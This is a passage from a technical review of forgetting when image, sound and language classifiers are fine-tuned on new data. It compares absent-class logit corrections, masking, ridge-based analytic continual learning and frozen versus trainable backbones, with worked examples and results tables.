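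*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of absent-class failures. In their main experiments, the researchers took classifiers trained on a full set of classes and fine-tuned them on a new style of image, using only some of the classes. They trained all the layers, so the features changed too. For example, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet on sketches of 500 of them (a dataset called ImageNet-S), then tested it on sketches of all 1,000.

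Accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to 3% on ImageNet-S, according to the paper's text, although its detailed results put the final figure at 5.3%. Averaged over ImageNet-S and ImageNet-R, a similar dataset of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. Accuracy on all classes together rose from 23.6% to 43.3% over the same two datasets, because accuracy on the classes in the training data improved so much.

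To find out whether the features were at fault, Mai and colleagues used a nearest-class-mean test. They set aside some labelled images of every class, including those absent from the fine-tuning data, and averaged the feature vectors of each class. They then scaled each test image's feature vector to length one and assigned the image to the class with the closest average. This test doesn't use the trained head, so the result depends only on the features. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% after fine-tuning, which means that fine-tuning had improved the features even for classes it never used.

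This did not happen on every dataset. Mai and colleagues report that the same measure fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on a set of flower photographs, and by about a point or less on a few others. Head-only training left the score for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S at 32.5%, as expected with fixed features.

They then looked at the whole model, head included, by splitting the softmax probability of an absent class c into two factors:

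p(c) = p(any absent class) × p(c, given that it is an absent class)

The second factor, how well the model tells absent classes apart, improved during fine-tuning. When the model could choose only among absent classes, its accuracy on ImageNet-S rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. But the first factor, the probability it gave to the absent classes as a group, was too low, so it mistook most of their images for one of the classes it had just trained on. Li and colleagues use almost the same split for heads on frozen backbones. They treat losing the ability to tell old classes apart and wrongly preferring new classes as separate problems.

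The formula for absent classes helps explain the pattern. The row for each absent class moves only along the feature vectors of local cases, weighted by small probabilities. If those vectors point in similar directions, the rows for absent classes also move in similar directions and keep much of their position relative to one another. Mai and colleagues found that these rows had moved in very similar directions, while the rows for classes in the training data had moved apart.

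Freezing the head and training the backbone does not avoid the problem either. When Mai and colleagues tried this, the features for absent classes were worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that lowering the logits for absent classes still reduces the loss, and that with the head frozen, training can lower them only by changing the features.

### Adding a constant to the absent logits

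If the logits of the absent classes have all fallen by a similar amount, raising them together should help. Mai and colleagues add one constant, γ, to the logit of every absent class before picking the class with the highest logit. In the worked example, any γ above 0.27 would restore the prediction of C.

Choosing γ is difficult without any images of the absent classes, and they propose two ways to do it. One takes each local training image, subtracts the average logit of the absent classes from the average logit of the incorrect local classes, and sets γ to the mean difference over all images. None of these classes is right for the image, so the two averages should be about equal in a balanced model.

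The other way to choose γ is to rehearse with the local classes. The developer splits them in two, fine-tunes the original model on one half as if the other were absent, and looks for the γ that gives both halves similar accuracy. After repeating this three times with different splits, the developer applies the resulting γ to the real model.

The table gives percent accuracy for these methods on two sets of benchmarks. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, and the training data included 30 of them. "Best γ" is the value that works best on the test data, which a real user could not know. The last row is for a model fine-tuned on images of all the classes.

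| | ImageNet-R/S: local classes | ImageNet-R/S: absent classes | ImageNet-R/S: all | Office-Home: local classes | Office-Home: absent classes | Office-Home: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 | 88.3 | 22.4 | 53.5 |
| γ from average logits | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 | 87.7 | 44.9 | 65.0 |
| γ from rehearsal | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
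| Best γ | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Trained on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 82.1 |

Setting a single number, γ, can recover much of the accuracy lost on the absent classes. On Office-Home, the rehearsal method brings these classes back to within 2.4 points of their original accuracy and keeps most of the gain on the local classes. Even with the best possible γ, however, accuracy on the absent classes is 16 to 22 points lower than that of a model trained on them.

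The correction can also go too far. On a third benchmark, a collection of eight image datasets, the rehearsal method cut accuracy on the local classes from 86.4% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

In the frozen feature model, the shift in an old case's logits depends on its overlap with the local data, so raising every absent class by the same amount corrects some old cases too much and others too little. It can also create errors on local cases. If A's logit is only 0.2 above C's on a true case of A, adding 0.3 to C's logit ranks C above A. For a finding like free air, a hospital may well accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, but it should make that choice deliberately, and it needs some labelled examples to do so.

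Mai and colleagues also tested head-only training. To compare methods without choosing a single γ, they varied it over its whole range and measured the area under the curve of accuracy on the absent classes against accuracy on the local ones. On ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches), the area was 0.083 for the original model, 0.218 after head-only training and 0.439 after full fine-tuning. On Office-Home, the figures were 0.499, 0.595 and 0.632. Head-only training therefore improves the trade-off that the correction can achieve, but on the renditions and sketches a large part of the benefit of full fine-tuning comes from the improved features.

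Measured by the same score, the result also depends on the optimizer. On Office-Home, ordinary gradient descent with momentum scored between 0.57 and 0.63 over a thousandfold range of learning rates. The five other optimizers, including Adam, were much more sensitive to their settings. Some combinations in Mai and colleagues' grid of settings scored 0.01 or 0.02, far below the original model, and no choice of γ could have fixed those models. With the smallest learning rate and no weight decay, all five scored at least 0.59.

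The effect also depends on which classes are missing. The area on ImageNet-S rose by 0.27 when the training sketches covered 118 randomly chosen classes, but by only 0.12 when they covered the 118 breeds and types of dog. Local data in practice are more like the dog set than the random one, since a site tends to see related cases. On Office-Home, with only five classes in the training data, accuracy among the absent classes fell.

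### Damaged rows in language models

Zheng and colleagues found that language models can also lose accuracy on old labels while their features still distinguish those labels well. They fine-tuned all the weights of several models in 15 stages on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant labelled by what the user wants. Each stage introduced new labels. Accuracy on the labels seen so far dropped from about 98% after the first stage to about 10% after the last. Pythia-410m, which has about 410 million weights, ended at 9%, but a new linear head trained on the same final backbone reached 91%. That head was trained on data from all 15 stages, so its accuracy measures what the features allow and doesn't show what a hospital could achieve with local data alone.

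They then found that the rows of old classes in the original head had turned away from the directions they had when those classes were in training. Length was not the main cause of the head's errors, because the rows of recent classes were not longer than those of old ones. Lesort and colleagues, by contrast, observed long rows for recent classes. Mai and colleagues found some of both problems. The rows of the classes in the training data grew longer, but scaling all rows to the same length raised absent-class accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S only from 3.5% to 3.8%. On Office-Home it helped more, raising accuracy from 22% to 30%. A correction that only equalizes row lengths will therefore often not be enough.

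A further experiment by Zheng and colleagues bears directly on head-only training. They gave Pythia-410m a cosine head, which ignores length and scores each class by the angle alone, and froze different parts of the model:

| What stays frozen after each stage | Final accuracy on CLINC150 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 |
| Backbone | 6.1 |
| Rows of old classes | 64.3 |
| Backbone and rows of old classes | 62.7 |

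Freezing the backbone made almost no difference, because training still rotated the head's old rows. Protecting those rows raised accuracy about tenfold, even when the backbone kept changing.

### Masking and frozen rows

Developers can prevent training from lowering the logits of classes absent from the local data by masking those logits. This means leaving them out of the softmax while the head trains and restoring them afterwards. The head's rows for those classes then receive no gradient and stay unchanged.

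In the worked example, suppose the local data contain classes A and B but not C. With C masked, the local case's probabilities become 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and the gradients are −0.375 and +0.375. The old case's logits change to 1.41 for A, −0.41 for B and 1.50 for C, so the model still narrowly predicts C. Masking keeps C's weights from changing, but a second step on the same local case raises the old case's logit for A to 1.66, and its prediction changes from C to A.

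The result also depends on the method. Freezing the row of C while leaving its logit in the softmax keeps the gradient for A at −0.5, and A's logit reaches 1.55 after a single step, just above C's 1.50. But if the local data contain only class A, masking all the other classes leaves a softmax with one class, whose probability is always 1, so the head learns nothing.

Masking works much better for sigmoid heads, because they compute each label's probability separately. If the hospital leaves free air out of the loss and turns off weight decay for the free air row, that row and its bias do not change, and with a frozen backbone every prediction about free air stays the same. Weight decay would otherwise shrink the row's weights even without a gradient.

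Lesort and colleagues tested two forms of masking on frozen backbones. Group masking updates only the rows of classes that occur in the current batch, and single masking updates only the row of the correct class. Both helped when new classes arrived one set after another, and single masking helped more. But the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the classes together. On Core50, a set of images of 50 household objects, an ordinary linear head trained on the shuffled data reached 76.3% accuracy, while the same head with single masking averaged 27.3% and varied widely between runs.

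The gradients may explain this. Under single masking, each image raises the logit of its own class but never lowers that of a wrong one, so the head gets no direct signal about the boundaries between classes, which are most of what it needs to learn from mixed data. Group masking avoids this problem, but it is the same as no masking when every class appears in every batch. A class that is rare in the local data, as free air was in the first example, still appears in some batches, so the developer would have to decide whether its few cases are enough to train on.

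New rows can also outscore old ones that are frozen. When Zheng and colleagues froze both the backbone and the old rows after a short initial round of full fine-tuning, a cosine head reached 76.0% on CLINC150 but an ordinary linear head reached only 19.1%. They attribute the gap to the length of the new rows, which can grow unchecked when the training data contains no old cases. Frozen rows also cannot adapt when a new class overlaps with an old one. In one of their text datasets, "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" arrive at different stages, and the best version of their method did worse on that dataset than some methods that train the whole model.

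Replaying stored examples of old classes can reduce forgetting. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues kept 200 old images and replayed them while training on new classes. Replay raised final accuracy from 25.0% to 52.7% when all rows of the head could change. Accuracy reached 71.4% when they froze the old rows, kept the old classes' logits in the softmax and gave old and new classes balanced weight in the loss. The stored images then trained the new rows not to outscore the old rows on old classes, and freezing prevented the old rows from overfitting to one or two examples per class.

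Lanzillotta and colleagues, who also trained the backbone, found that a few stored examples kept the features of old classes separable, but the head needed far more. Many boundaries classify a handful of stored examples perfectly, and most of them are wrong for the rest of the class.

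## Fitting one head to old and new data together

Replaying a few stored images per class helps, but it leaves the head with too few examples of each old class. A frozen backbone makes it possible to keep many more in little storage space, because the head needs only each image's feature vector, which stays valid as long as the backbone is unchanged.

### Storing feature vectors

In feature replay, a developer stores the feature vectors of old scans and trains the head on them together with the vectors of the local scans, using any loss. Classes that are absent from the local data then still have examples in training. The developer can also run the new head on the old vectors to see which predictions got worse. A ResNet-18 feature vector takes about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 150 for an uncompressed colour image at the network's usual input size, so the vectors of 100,000 old scans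 fit in roughly 205 megabytes.

The hypothetical hospital doesn't have the vendor's old scans, so the vendor would have to supply their feature vectors. These vectors are still data about individual patients, and removing the names doesn't make them anonymous, because they can reveal details such as which medical centre a scan came from.

### Replacing the old data with two sums

With a ridge fit, the developer doesn't need individual vectors at all. A ridge fit chooses the weights that minimize the squared difference between the logits and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

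W = (R + λI)⁻¹ C

where I is the identity matrix, and R and C are sums over all the training cases:

R = Σ f(x) f(x)ᵀ and C = Σ f(x) y(x)ᵀ

Each entry of R is the product of two features, summed over the cases. Each column of C is the sum of the feature vectors of one class. Here W has one column per class instead of one row, so the logits are Wᵀf(x). The formula comes from setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives (R + λI)W = C. An extra feature that always equals 1 replaces b.

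With 512 features, R takes about 1 megabyte however many scans went into it, and C takes about 20 kilobytes for ten classes. To add local data, the developer computes both sums for the local scans, adds them to the old ones and solves for W again:

R_new = R_old + R_local and C_new = C_old + C_local

A new class adds a column to C. Old cases contribute only zeros to that column because their target for the new class is 0. In *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use −1 instead of 0 as the target for wrong classes, so they also store the sum of all old feature vectors to fill in the new column.

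Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the new head is the same one that a ridge fit on all the old and new data at once would give. Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *ACIL*, proved this for a version that updates the old head directly:

W_new = W_old + (R_new + λI)⁻¹ Σ f(x′) e(x′)ᵀ

The sum runs over the local cases, and e(x′) is the target minus the old head's logits. Multiplying both sides by R_new + λI turns the first term on the right into C_old + R_local W_old and the second into C_local − R_local W_old. These add up to C_new, which confirms the formula.

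A gradient step on the squared loss uses the same errors but multiplies them all by one learning rate. In the ridge update, the inverse matrix makes the correction smaller in directions where there was plenty of old data. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace the underlying method, recursive least squares, back to Gauss.

Experiments are consistent with the proof. In *DS-AL*, Zhuang, He and colleagues (2024) trained a network on half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, froze the backbone and added the other classes in stages. Final accuracy was 58.17% with 5 stages and 58.15% with 50. In *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran G-ACIL, a successor to ACIL, on ImageNet-R. With one of their backbones, it reached 81.53% whether the 200 classes arrived five or ten at a time.

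### Conditions and limits

The method requires a squared loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each case depends on that case's current probabilities, so two fixed sums can't replace the data. If the vendor trained its head with cross-entropy, someone must first refit it as a ridge head on the old data, and the refit alone may change some old predictions.

The features must also stay the same. If the batch normalization averages drift, for example, the local vectors no longer match those in the old sums.

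Finally, the sums and the inverse must be accurate enough. Rounding errors are usually small, but Li, Zou and colleagues explain that very wide feature vectors can contain many nearly redundant features. R is then close to having no inverse, and inverting it magnifies the rounding errors. The penalty λ helps with this. When Zhuang, Weng and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.30% to 51.12%.

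Even when these conditions hold, a joint fit may not suit the hospital. If the vendor has 100,000 scans and the hospital has 1,000, the local scans make up only about 1% of the data and barely change the head. The developer can give them more weight by multiplying the local sums by, say, 20, which has the same effect as including each local scan 20 times.

A joint fit also assumes that the right answers stay the same, as *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) points out for methods like ACIL. If two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently, the joint head learns a compromise. Peng and Vidal warn that recursive least squares can perform poorly on every task when the tasks need very different weights. Engineers have long dealt with changing data with a "forgetting factor", which deliberately shrinks the influence of older data at each update.

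Sums reveal less about individual patients than stored vectors do, but they aren't automatically anonymous. Zhuang, Weng and colleagues state that nobody can reconstruct the original samples from their stored matrix alone, which is the inverse of R + λI. They don't prove or test this, and they note that privacy in their field means not reusing past examples, which may differ from its meaning elsewhere. Their system also stores W, and multiplying W by R + λI gives back C. If only one old scan shows free air, the free air column of C is that scan's feature vector. Before sharing its sums, a vendor should check how many patients contribute to each column.

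### What random projections add

A joint fit cannot overcome the limits of a linear head. Li, Zou and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen backbone, using all the ImageNet-R classes at once, and reached 67.23% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data reached 83.67%.

*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gets more out of frozen features by adding a layer between the backbone and the head. Each of the layer's outputs is a random weighted sum of the backbone's features, passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer has more outputs than inputs, and its weights never change, so it cannot cause forgetting. *RanPAC* then fits the head to these outputs with the same kind of sums as before.

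The nonlinear function is essential because a linear head on linear combinations of features can do no more than a linear head on the features themselves. In the earlier example, which a linear head can't fit, a finding is present when exactly one of two features, a and b, equals 1. ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 when the finding is present and 0 when it is absent. Random weights won't produce exactly these two terms, but with enough random combinations the head can usually compute a similar function.

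In Zhuang, Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, a similar random layer that expanded 64 features to 8,000 raised average accuracy from 52.99% to 66.30%. However, R then has 64 million entries, about ten times as many numbers as it would take to store 20 CIFAR-100 images per class. On ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, R would hold only about a fiftieth as many numbers as 20 stored images per class.

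Random projections don't always help. Li, Zou and colleagues tried 10,000 random features on ImageNet-R without first adapting the backbone and reached 63.00% accuracy, lower than that of the ordinary linear head trained on all the classes. When they used data from the first stage to choose which random features to keep, accuracy rose to 70.09%.

McDonnell and colleagues also recommend training small added modules in the backbone on the first batch of classes before freezing everything. Training them changes the features, so a hospital that did this could no longer use sums the vendor had computed earlier.

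### How old predictions still change

Fitting old and new data together prevents new training from overwriting the head, but the logits for old classes can still change. *SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, 2026) calls the cause spectral interference. All classes share the matrix R, so new data that change R also change the weights of old classes, even if C stays the same for those classes.

In an example with a single feature and λ = 1, the old data contain three scans with free air, where the feature is 2, 2 and 1. The feature is 0 on all other old scans. R is then 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and C for free air is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The hospital now adds ten scans of a new class, "bowel loop", and the feature is 1 on each of them.

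| | Old data | Old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| R | 9 | 19 |
| C for free air | 5 | 5 |
| Weight for free air | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| C for bowel loop | none | 10 |
| Weight for bowel loop | none | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Free air logit of an old scan with value 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bowel loop logit of the same scan | none | 1.0 |

The weight for free air has halved, and the new head classifies all three old free air scans as bowel loops. A ridge fit on all thirteen scans at once gives exactly the same result.

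The new class scored higher than free air because it has the larger C, 10 against 5. The halving alone did not cause these errors, because with a single feature, adding to R shrinks every class's weight by the same factor and leaves the classes in the same order.

Shrinkage can change the order of the classes when it affects some features more than others. Suppose the pneumonia score depends on a second feature, with a weight of 0.4 that the new scans don't change. A free air scan with the value 2 on both features used to score 1.0 for free air and 0.8 for pneumonia. Its free air score is now 0.5 and its pneumonia score is still 0.8, so pneumonia ranks above free air even if bowel loop is not an option.

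In general, if new data add δ to R along a direction where the old value was r, and C stays the same, the old weight in that direction shrinks by the fraction

δ / (r + λ + δ)

In the example, this is 10/20, or one half. If r had been 99 instead of 9, the same new data would have reduced the weight by only 9%. When δ is the same in each direction, Hartley and colleagues' formula gives the least interference in the directions that dominated the old data, although they argue that interference is worst there. New data from the same backbone may well add more in those directions, however. A rare finding that depends on a feature few old scans share is more exposed to interference.

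A developer who keeps the old sums separately can detect some of this damage without any old scans. For one class, the total squared error on the old data is

wᵀ R_old w − 2 wᵀ c_old + n

where w is the class's column of W, c_old is its column of C_old, and n is its number of old cases. For free air, this rises from 0.25 to about 1.06. It is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which scans changed or whether any prediction flipped.

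### Whether to call this forgetting

Zhuang, Weng and colleagues describe ACIL as having "absolute memorization", and Zhuang, He and colleagues call the update in DS-AL "non-forgetting". Both groups mean that the updated head matches one trained on all the data at once. Hartley and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean the drift on old classes.

Both descriptions can be correct. The sums keep everything a ridge fit needs from the old data, but the best joint head may still fail on cases the old head got right. In the example, the joint head gets ten of the thirteen scans right but misses every case of free air. Keeping more of the old data can't fix this, since the fit already uses all of it. The developer would have to give the free air scans more weight, find features that separate them from bowel loops, or keep the old head for that label.

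Zhuang, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ACIL, does not eliminate measured forgetting. They point out that a network trained on 100 classes does worse on the first 50 than one trained on those 50 alone. After ACIL learned the remaining classes, accuracy on the first half fell by 9.0 to 9.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.75 to 3.45 on ImageNet. The best of the compared methods that replay stored images lost 10 to 11.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.5 to 14.4 on ImageNet.

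SimpleCIL, a method much like the nearest-class-mean test, shows how much forgetting added classes can cause by themselves. Its class averages never change and it has no shared R, so it can forget only by assigning old cases to new classes. In Li, Zou and colleagues' tests with ten classes per stage, average forgetting on ImageNet-R was 7.7 points for SimpleCIL and 7.2 for G-ACIL. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the figures were 11.6 and 12.4. These similar totals make it doubtful that spectral interference explains most of G-ACIL's loss, though they don't prove that the two methods forget for the same reason. The figures may not apply to a hospital that keeps the same labels, because it has no new classes to compete with the old ones.

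The average can also hide a trade-off between old and new classes. DS-AL adds a second ridge fit that corrects errors left by the first. On ImageNet, the second fit raised final accuracy from about 56% to 58%. Accuracy rose from 36.61% to 43.56% on the classes added later but fell from 75.48% to 72.79% on the original classes.

### Protecting the main directions

To reduce the drift, SPARCL freezes part of each old class's weights. It finds the directions that account for most of R, 95% by default, and keeps the old weights fixed along them, so the frozen part of an old logit stays exactly the same. SPARCL uses only the remaining directions to update the old weights and fit new classes.

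This means the head no longer equals the one joint training would produce, and it can make new classes harder to learn. If SPARCL froze the single feature in the worked example, free air would keep its weight of 0.5 and the new class would have no weight on that feature, so the head would classify all ten bowel loop scans as free air. Rare findings may also get little protection, because directions that few old scans share are likely to fall outside the frozen part.

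Hartley and colleagues compared SPARCL with other methods on a frozen vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives percent accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over ten stages. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. REAL is another successor to ACIL. Fly-CL expands the features into a large vector that is mostly zeros, then fits a ridge regression.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
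|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIL | 90.05 | 88.48 | 78.52 | 60.71 |
| REAL | 92.62 | 91.35 | 81.28 | 64.22 |
| RanPAC | 94.15 | 92.58 | 83.10 | 67.41 |
| Fly-CL | 93.95 | 93.71 | 83.28 | 67.85 |
| SPARCL | 94.52 | 94.28 | 83.85 | 68.70 |

SPARCL leads on all four datasets, but by less than one point, and the figures are in serious doubt. The paper's appendix lists CIFAR-100 accuracy stage by stage, falling from about 90% to about 70%, which cannot average to the values in the table. The paper's other ImageNet-R results for SPARCL are 56% to 59%, far below 83.85%, with no clear explanation for the gap. The small lead is therefore weak evidence that freezing the main directions helps.

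Other researchers' results support only part of the ranking. Hu and colleagues gave every method the same ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. ACIL and RanPAC were nearly equal on CIFAR-100, at 89.41% and 89.30%, so the four-point gap in the table did not appear. RanPAC beat ACIL by about 2.6 points on both CUB-200 and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, with five classes per stage, Li, Zou and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 53.50% for RanPAC and 45.05% for G-ACIL. These results independently support RanPAC's advantage on the harder datasets, although some of that advantage may come from adapting the backbone in the first stage. Neither group tested SPARCL.

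## How much is forgotten: experiments with frozen and trainable backbones

A developer who adapts a downloaded model usually has neither its old training data nor the sums needed for a joint fit, so they must train on the local data alone and choose which layers to change. A fair comparison of these choices has to measure accuracy on the new tasks as well as forgetting, because leaving the model unchanged would avoid forgetting entirely. The comparison also depends on whether tasks share a head. If each task has its own, training on a new task can't overwrite an old head, so any forgetting comes from changes in the backbone.

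### Language tasks in sequence

Pandey's main experiment with BERT-base compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. The four tasks, in order, were judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Over five runs with different random seeds, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Forgetting was at least 12.1% in every full fine-tuning run and at most 2.1% in every LoRA run. With full fine-tuning, scores fell by 23.7 points on paraphrases, 21.4 on grammar and 14.4 on the first task.

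Full fine-tuning nevertheless finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Adding the forgetting back to these figures gives the average accuracy on a task just after training on it, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% across the four validation sets, so LoRA may have forgotten little because it had learned little. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. A repeat with RoBERTa-base, a similar model, gave the same pattern. Forgetting was 24.2% for full fine-tuning and 1.7% for LoRA, and final accuracy was 64.8% and 59.3%.

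Low forgetting and high final accuracy are different goals. Pandey also tried elastic weight consolidation, which trains all the weights but penalizes changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks. In its best setting, forgetting was 15.5%, yet final accuracy was 67.0%, higher than with either other method, though with different random seeds.

In the six-task LoRA run, average forgetting was 5.6% and final accuracy was 53.8%, but accuracy on the paraphrase task alone fell by 36 to 38 points. The average covers five earlier tasks, so the total loss was only about 28 points, and the other four tasks must together have gained roughly 9. The model may have switched from answering "yes" to every paraphrase pair to answering "no" to every pair. About 68% of the pairs in the validation set are paraphrases, so that switch would lower accuracy by 37 points.

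Pandey doesn't say whether the tasks shared a head. They could have, since each has two possible answers, and a shared head would make such a switch easier. The results therefore can't separate forgetting in the head from forgetting in the backbone.

### How much to freeze

In an exploratory experiment with three runs per setting, Pandey froze different parts of BERT-base:

| What trains | Share of weights frozen | Average forgetting |
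|---|---|---|
| Last two layers and head | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Last layer and head | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| Last layer without its attention weights, and head | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Head, with all 12 layers frozen | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA in all layers, and head | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Forgetting drops sharply once about 95% of the weights are frozen. However, the step from 93.0% to 95.1% froze the attention weights of the last layer, so the experiment can't show whether the drop came from freezing more weights or from freezing those in particular. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on the new tasks, so the settings that forgot least may again have learned least.

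The head-only row trains more than the last layer. It has 592,000 trainable weights, but a two-class linear head on BERT's 768 features needs only 1,538. The difference matches the size of BERT's pooler, a 768 by 768 layer just before the head. If the pooler was trained, the features that reached the linear head also changed. In a separate test with GPT-2, a fully frozen backbone averaged 67.1% accuracy over four tasks, and full fine-tuning averaged 70.1%.

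There is no theoretical reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, analyse a linear model in which most weights stay frozen and a small block retrains for each task. They show that freezing forgets less than training everything if the tasks need similar enough weights. When the block has more weights than there are new examples, one term in the expected forgetting is

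(n/p) · |q₂ − q₁|²

where n is the number of new examples, p is the number of trainable weights, and q₁ and q₂ are the true values of the trainable block for the old and new tasks. This forgetting happens in the retrained block itself, so freezing the rest of the model doesn't remove it. The best size for the block also depends on the noise in the data and on how different the tasks are.

### Sound recordings and fruit

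Casciotti and Mesaros measured forgetting in their growing sound classifier with mean average precision (mAP). For each class, this score reflects how well the network ranks recordings that contain the sound above those that don't. The researchers used two collections of recordings, AudioSet and FSD50K, and tried several ways to protect what the network had learned.

Training only the head caused by far the least forgetting, with average mAP on earlier classes falling by 0.2 to 0.5 points. It fell by 3.5 to 9.3 points with knowledge distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs, and by 10 to 22 points with methods that protected some or all of the network's convolution kernels (the small filters that pick out patterns in the sound). The published tables also include a second measure of forgetting, which by definition should be at least as large as these losses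 but is smaller. The exact sizes are therefore doubtful, though head-only training shows the least forgetting on both measures.

When Casciotti and Mesaros trained only the head, almost nothing was forgotten, which doesn't support their conclusion that forgetting happens mainly in the head. Little was lost because their loss covers only the classes of the current step, which in a sigmoid head has the same effect as masking the old classes. The weight rows for those old classes receive no gradient, so the shared head behaves almost like a set of separate heads. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training could change the old rows, and freezing the backbone barely helped.

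The network lost 10 to 16 points even with every kernel protected, which suggests that something other than the head caused much of the forgetting in the other set-ups. The head-only set-up also froze the batch normalization layers, so changes in those layers may account for part of the difference.

Head-only training also gave better results on the new classes than the other methods, but its mAP on them was still 5 to 9 points lower than that of a network trained on all the classes together. The old and new sounds came from the same collection, so the frozen features were more likely to suit both. The shortfall could be larger for local data from a different source.

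Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, varied how many layers they froze in YOLOv8n, a small network that finds and labels objects in photographs. The network already recognized the 80 kinds of object in the COCO dataset, and they trained it to find six kinds of fruit, using separate heads for the old and new classes. Training only the new head, a small stack of layers, gave a mean average precision (mAP) of 67.5% on fruit. Training the last part of the backbone as well raised this to 75.2%, and unfreezing five more layers raised it to 77.3%.

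The COCO score was 36.7% in all three cases. This is guaranteed when the backbone is frozen and the old head is kept separate, but it is surprising in the other two cases, because changing the backbone normally makes a fixed old head perform worse, as Li and Hoiem found. Gandhi and Gandhi confirmed that the backbone weights had changed, but did not make clear whether the COCO head received features from the changed layers or the original ones. If it received the original features, the test could not have detected forgetting. No run trained all the layers, so the study is better evidence of what head-only training fails to learn than of how safe deeper training is.

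### What a fresh probe recovers

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* measures how much lost accuracy a new head can recover after the backbone changes. Davari and colleagues trained all the layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes each, with a separate head for each task. Accuracy on the first task was 82.2% just after training on it and 20.8% after the tenth task. A new linear head, trained on all of the first task's training data, reached 64.8%, recovering about 72% of the lost accuracy.

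A network four times as wide lost just as much accuracy with its old head, ending at 21.2%, but a fresh head raised it to 70.5%. Measuring only the old head's accuracy would have suggested that the extra width made no difference. In another test, Davari and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half. The old head's accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 64%, while fresh heads scored 85.8% before the second task and 80.1% after it. Fresh heads attached to earlier layers lost about a percentage point or less, and on the two earliest blocks they gained slightly.

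These recoveries required all the old training data, which few sites have. A method from Davari and colleagues needed only five stored images per class. They trained the backbone with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, then classified test images by the nearest class mean. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, compared with 20.8% for the old head.

Another of their results supports the earlier objection that a fresh head's success doesn't prove the old features survived. When the network made only one pass over the data, it scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it and 12.2% at the end, but a fresh head then reached 39.8%. The extra accuracy probably came from additional training on old data and from features learned on later tasks. Trivedi and Melwani acknowledge this problem, so they combined probes with saved earlier versions of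 the network and a reset of its classifier.

A probe can't detect forgetting when the backbone is frozen. A hospital could get the same probe results as before even though the head it uses misses more cases of free air.

The studies so far used different tests and measures, so the rows in this table are not a ranking:

| Study | Model and task order | What trains | Heads | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy |
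|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | BERT-base, four language tasks | All layers | Not stated | 19.9 | 64.5% |
| Pandey | Same | LoRA and head | Not stated | 0.6 | 59.5% |
| Pandey | Same | Head, probably with pooler | Not stated | 3.1 | Not given |
| Pandey | BERT-base, six language tasks | LoRA and head | Not stated | 5.6 | 53.8% |
| Casciotti and Mesaros | Sound network, 30 classes and then five more at each of four steps | Head | Shared, but no gradient for old rows | 0.2–0.5 mAP | 5–9 points below joint training on new classes |
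| Gandhi and Gandhi | YOLOv8n, COCO and then fruit | Head | Separate | 0 | 67.5% mAP on fruit |
| Gandhi and Gandhi | Same | Layers 10 to 22, including head | Separate | 0 (doubtful) | 77.3% mAP on fruit |
| Davari and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 in ten tasks | All layers | Separate | 61.4 on the first task | 35.5% |

### New data unlike the training data

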